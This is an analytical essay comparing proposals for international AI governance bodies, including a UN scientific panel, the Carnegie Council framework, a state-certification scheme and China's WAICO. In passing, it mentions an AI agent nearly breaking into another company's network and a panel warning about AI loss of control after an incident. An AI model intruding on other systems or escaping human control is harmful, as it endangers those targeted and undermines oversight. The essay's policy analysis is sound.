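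The brief came out on 21 September, which is very quick by IPCC standards but too late for the early response the Council had in mind. It also depended on companies that had already disclosed their cases, and the panel's duties do not include collecting reports of undisclosed ones. The panel itself noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a strong argument for a shared database, which the panel would have been the most natural body to host.

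Other organisations do some of this work. The panel's July report lists independent incident databases at the OECD and MIT, and notes that providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market will have to report serious incidents. The EU rule has legal force, which neither observatory design offered, but it applies only within the EU market.

Such records would be hard to combine because they may count different things. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. The paper's working definition includes near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. If an operator stopped an AI agent moments before it broke into another company's network, a database that counts only actual harm would omit the case, even though it may be the kind of warning regulators need. Agreeing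 on a definition would be a useful first task for an observatory and wouldn't require a treaty.

A system registry and a provenance registry would be harder to build. Mulgan and colleagues pointed to a national registry in Singapore in 2023 and thought similar schemes would eventually have to become global. The obstacle to a provenance registry is that developers of proprietary models disclose "nothing substantial" about them, in the panel's words. Even when a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), outsiders can adapt the model but not reproduce it. A provenance registry that relied on voluntary entries would probably have good records of the open models and very little on the leading closed ones.

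The panel is more cautious about recommending policy than Mulgan and colleagues would have been. Its September brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and leaves governments to choose among them. This protects the panel's scientific standing but is less helpful to a government that has nobody to turn an option into a law. The panel reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Model laws would have been more useful to the rest than another assessment.

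### The panel's independence and political weight

Governments argued over how much influence they should have on the panel. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such link. The final resolution did not define the panel's rules of procedure, whereas a plenary of all member states decides the IPCC's rules.

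Oweke took part in that argument himself, but his central point is sound. Too much government involvement damages a panel's credibility, and too little can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. He also points out that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, which is a real drawback because the briefs deal with the newest and most contested events.

Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big US technology firms, according to Oweke. Without such people, the panel would have known less about how companies build the most advanced systems. The Carnegie Council's framework set stricter limits on companies. However, the panel sets no norms, so a company would gain less by capturing it.

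The panel is also formally independent of the UN. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. Oweke reports that governments were unwilling to let that office run the secretariat alone, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and money.

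The UN chose this design against the advice of Pouget and colleagues, who had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The first fear looks exaggerated so far, because in September the panel warned that stopping the OpenAI incident was no assurance that humans would keep control of more capable agents. The second is harder to dismiss. A separate group of independent experts already writes the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio has also led. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* page describes it as a synthesis of evidence without specific policy recommendations. Independent scientists now produce two quick reports, and the panel has no counterpart to the line-by-line approval that ties governments to the IPCC's findings.

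AEI also doubted the UN's power and funding, because the UN cannot enforce resolutions on AI and depends on contributions from member states, above all the United States, which was reassessing its support for international organisations. Ressa was open about the first problem, telling UN News (2026) that only a multilateral solution would work and then asking of the UN, "will its Member States move?"

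In EJIL: Talk!, Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns reviewed the statements made at the Geneva Dialogue. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights, but the reviewers found no reference to them in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. They also saw little agreement on basic principles of governance. They thought the theme that could produce commitments was access to AI, together with the capacity to govern it. The Council designed its registry of system histories for countries that lack the resources to evaluate AI themselves, so the registry may have the best chance of winning broad support of anything in the two observatory designs, provided its backers present it as help for buyers and not as a check on compliance.

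## Other proposals for an international AI body

Three other proposals for an international AI body appeared within three months of the Carnegie Council's framework, and some of the same people worked on them. They differ from it mainly in how they would secure compliance. The Council would start with voluntary cooperation and add limited enforcement later, while the most detailed of the other plans would rely on trade restrictions.

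### The Marcus and Reuel agency

The earliest proposal appeared in The Economist in April 2023. In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, Marcus and Reuel warned that generative AI could increase cybercrime, spread misinformation and help people design deadly toxins. They called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI, guided by governments, large technology companies, non-profits and academics, that would look for governance and technical solutions together.

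Soon afterwards, Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he was recruiting collaborators and needed help from philanthropists. He noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer with whom he disagrees about a lot, had just called for leading scientists to collaborate on controlling AI. A non-profit could start quickly because it needs donors and staff but no treaty. But it would depend on "buy-in", and the companies that most need restraint may be the least willing to give it.

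Both authors had links to the framework. Marcus attended one of the June workshops, and Reuel co-wrote the soft-law paper as well as the certification proposal described below. The proposals are therefore less independent than they look, and their shared preference for a neutral technical body is slightly weaker evidence that the idea is sound.

### Four institutions for advanced AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) covers highly capable, general-purpose systems. It first identifies jobs that might need doing internationally, such as setting safety standards or widening access to AI, then groups them into four possible institutions. Several of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

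**A Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to assess opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate change. Ho and colleagues doubted that it would have enough research to assess, because there was little on the risks of advanced AI, whereas the IPCC's latest assessment drew on 14,000 papers. They suggested that the commission could publish research agendas and hold conferences to encourage more studies, but thought that less formal panels might keep up with the technology better.

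An **Advanced AI Governance Organisation** would set international standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. In the lightest form of monitoring, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could also check each state's regulations, or inspectors could visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. They cited the Marcus and Reuel article as a discussion of this type of institution.

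**A Frontier AI Collaborative** would be a public-private partnership that acquires or develops advanced AI and supplies it to countries that the market serves poorly. One precedent is Gavi, which funds vaccination in low-income countries. The Collaborative could offer access as a reward to states that accept regulation. But the most capable general-purpose systems can be misused, so distributing them widely could spread the danger along with the benefits. Many countries would also need training and infrastructure before they could make much use of them.

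**An AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models they need to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. It would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Companies might refuse to share their models, and the project could draw safety researchers away from AI developers.

The Council's observatory would do much of the commission's work, and its normative governance capability would do some of the governance organisation's. Its free auditing tools overlap a little with the safety project, and they would help a poor country check an AI system but not obtain one. The framework has nothing like the Collaborative, which is a surprising gap given AIEI's concern with inequality.

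The commission has come closest of the four to being created. The UN scientific panel does a similar job for a wider range of AI, and its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote the paper with Ho.

New America's *Complexity and Global AI Governance* lists the framework and the paper by Ho and colleagues among several "thoughtful, robust proposals". That praise is generous if the two are judged as designs, since Ho and colleagues explicitly left open whether their institutions should be new, and the Council called its own text a skeleton.

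### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, went into much more detail about enforcement in August. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify a state's oversight of AI and leave the oversight of companies to that state. The scheme would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI. The organisation develops the details with national regulators and companies.
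2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. In one version, it would license very large models, the companies that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies.
3. The organisation audits the state. It checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it, and certifies the state if the answer to both is yes.
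4. Participating states pass trade laws. They refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified states, and they can also refuse to export advanced chips to those states.
5. In a stronger version, a state must pass these trade laws to get its own certificate.

Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the results. If the US regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. This gives the country a strong reason to improve without ICAO having to punish anyone.

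The fifth step addresses the free-rider problem that usually weakens international enforcement. Punishing a violator is burdensome, so each government would rather leave it to others. If the trade laws are already in force, the punishment happens by default, and a government has to make a political effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch. It could also collapse if a few large markets left.

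They also note that the organisation would not need a treaty to give it specific powers, because national laws would provide the enforcement. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, however, thought that the framework's enforcement body was the only part that required a treaty. Reuel endorsed both positions, and they are compatible if a treaty is needed only when a body imposes penalties itself. The Council could have asked its body to judge compliance and left the penalties to national trade law, which would have removed one of the main reasons for delaying the body.

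Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, as evidence that the approach can work. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is decent evidence that governments change their laws under such pressure, but it doesn't show that money laundering fell. They also cite the fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, though better aircraft surely account for much of that fall.

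There are three difficulties with applying the scheme to AI:

- Software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. A ban on imports would do little about a model that anyone can download.
- The threat is weakest against the states that matter most. A country could easily give up AI from a small supplier, but refusing all American or all Chinese AI would be very costly unless other large markets did the same.
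- A certificate is only as reliable as the home regulator. Trager and colleagues keep international inspectors away from the leading companies on purpose, because inspectors could learn technical secrets and pass them to rival states. The price is that other countries have to trust a regulator that may want its own industry to win.

Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would give those states a reason to join, but would also make it easier for them to keep the standards low.

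### How the framework compares

| | Framework | Marcus and Reuel | Ho and colleagues | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems in general | AI in general | Advanced, general-purpose AI | Mainly civilian frontier AI |
| Main function | Report on AI, compare standards, supply tools and promote compliance | Find governance and technical solutions | Assess risks, set standards, widen access or do safety research | Certify how states oversee AI |
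| Legal basis | Soft law first, with a treaty for the enforcement body | A non-profit organisation | Left open | National laws |
| Host | An existing neutral body for the observatory, and UN agencies for enforcement | A new agency | New or existing bodies | An independent non-profit, a public-private partnership or the UN |
| Source of compliance | Published reports, certificates and, later, limited enforcement | Buy-in | Shared views of risk, technical help and possibly access to AI or trade limits | Access to markets and chips |
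| Role of companies | Provide tools and advice, with no final say | Help guide the agency | Provide models and join partnerships | Help develop standards and answer to national regulators |

The framework could start sooner than the certification scheme, because its observatory needs a host, money and some willing contributors, while the scheme needs agreed standards, working regulators and trade laws in several large markets. But more than three years later, nobody has set up the observatory or the certification scheme.

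The framework also covers everyday systems. The certification scheme's suggested threshold for licensing a model was 10^24 computing operations in training. Specialised products like the chest X-ray tool and the algorithm behind Rotterdam's trouble with welfare payments would almost certainly fall far below it. For most people in 2023, such products were a more likely source of harm than a frontier model. But a regulator that watches a few dozen large developers has a much easier job than an observatory that tries to follow everything. Ho and colleagues warned that even the narrower job would be difficult, since models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next.

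The framework's choices lead to weak compliance. If the maker of the X-ray tool refused to fix it, the framework's reviewers could at most withdraw a stamp. Under the certification scheme, a government that neglected its duties could risk its whole AI industry's access to foreign markets. That threat is far stronger but also blunt, and no international body would decertify a country over a single medical product. The two approaches would work reasonably well together. The observatory's records would help buyers choose ordinary products, and certification would deal only with failures to regulate the most dangerous systems.

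The proposals also differ on industry's role. The Council wanted companies to have no final say over norms. Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, would have the organisation develop standards with companies, and they consider a public-private partnership whose governing body could include companies. The Council's rule is safer for the final vote.

### The case against a single agency

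Ryan Nabil, who directs technology policy at a Washington think tank, opposed a single agency in a letter to the UN technology envoy before the advisory body's first meeting. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, his essay based on the letter, argues that AI creates separate problems in separate fields: autonomous weapons in arms control, facial recognition in human rights, and unequal access to AI in development policy. Nabil thinks one agency would be unlikely to handle all three well.

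Nabil also rejects the nuclear comparison. Nuclear power needs reactors, fissile material and often classified knowledge, and a handful of states dominate it. The inputs for AI are mostly digital and easier to obtain, and private companies do much of the development. Most importantly, rival governments broadly agree that nuclear proliferation is bad for them, but they disagree about which long-term AI risks are real. In autumn 2023, India, Russia and three other countries voted against even a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons, while China and seven others abstained.

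Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, draw on international relations to argue that states are reluctant to trust one another because they see AI as a source of economic and military advantage. At the first Security Council meeting on AI, for example, a Chinese delegate complained that US export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. International institutions could ease this mistrust, but many have overlapping mandates and have adapted badly to growing membership. Roberts and colleagues point out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. An equivalent for AI would need unprecedented access to private companies and would be at higher risk of capture by them.

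Some scholars prefer to strengthen what they call the "weak regime complex", the loosely connected set of institutions that already deal with AI. Climate policy is their main precedent. After the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, the emphasis moved from a single central agreement to action by many governments, cities and companies, with the IPCC providing shared information. They admit that AI is more competitive and involves more disputes over values, which limits the comparison.

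Most of this hardly applies to the framework, which relies on several bodies, many of which already exist. Nabil's own suggestions, such as a UN information hub for developing countries and more work on standards at the ITU, are close to what the Council proposed. Roberts and colleagues would also welcome authoritative expert information that different institutions could unite around.

But some of the objections apply. Roberts and colleagues warn that every new institution risks fragmenting the field further. They note that ISO, IEC, IEEE and ITU all write AI standards, so companies can choose the most convenient forum. A neutral technical organisation might reduce this problem if everyone accepted its judgement about which standards had prevailed, but otherwise it would add another forum.

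Roberts and colleagues' evidence on voluntary agreements counts more heavily against the Council's proposal. All 193 UNESCO members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to apply its policy tools by the time the paper was written. UNESCO is one of the three agencies that the Council wanted to develop the enforcement body. Using existing agencies saves time, but it also means inheriting their disputes. Klein and Patrick's Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) describes increasingly contentious elections for the leadership of ITU, another of the three.

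Roberts and colleagues also disagree with the Council about the OECD. They know that some states see it as unrepresentative, but suggest that it could provide expertise for now, preferably at the G20's request. They thought a UN expert body would be desirable but doubted that it was viable. The UN created its scientific panel the following year, so they were too pessimistic about that, and the case for relying on the OECD is now weaker.

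### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest proposal for an international AI body came from China. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed the body at a Shanghai conference in July 2025. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the UN.

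On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the ceremony, but Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia; the United States did not sign.

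Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that there were 38 founding members and that China was the first to approve the agreement. WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational.

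WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It also aims to widen access to AI, and China says it will focus on building capacity in the Global South. In this respect it is closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative than to an IAEA for AI, and it addresses the need that the Council's framework left out.

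The Council argued for soft law on the assumption that a treaty would take a long time, yet China went from a public proposal to a signed agreement in under a year. But founding an organisation for cooperation among willing states is much easier than getting rival powers to accept limits on their AI. The Council's assumption still looks right for a treaty that sets such limits.

WAICO could also make the neutral technical organisation's job harder. Roberts and colleagues had already seen signs that China and the West were forming separate governance systems for AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, places WAICO within a US-Chinese rivalry over AI that reminds him of the Cold War. If WAICO's members harmonise their standards while Western countries follow different ones, a count of global acceptance could find two leading standards. A health ministry buying an X-ray tool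 would then have to choose between the two blocs' standards, which the Council hoped to spare it.

### Newer calls for an agency or a passport

Some writers want a stronger organisation than the one China has founded. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog starts from China's 2025 proposal and argues for a treaty-based WAICO that could harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology to countries that lack it. The post uses the IAEA as its precedent, so all of Nabil's objections to the nuclear comparison apply to it. The rivalry between the United States and China also makes it hard to imagine either country letting an organisation based in the other monitor its leading companies.

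In November 2025, the World Economic Forum (2025) published a call for a task force to draft the charter of a new global institution. It also called for willing countries and companies to launch a "model passport" to make AI more transparent and trustworthy. The name resembles the Council's technology passport, but that alone doesn't show that the idea was borrowed. Starting with volunteers would avoid the wait for a UN mandate, but the companies with the most to hide would not join.

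The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition*, a Cambridge policy paper from January 2026, by contrast recommends cooperation in specific fields over a comprehensive agreement on principles. It draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. This approach would suit the technology passport. Health regulators already know how to assess medical products and have practical reasons to share the work, so a passport for medical AI could start before governments agree on one for everything else.
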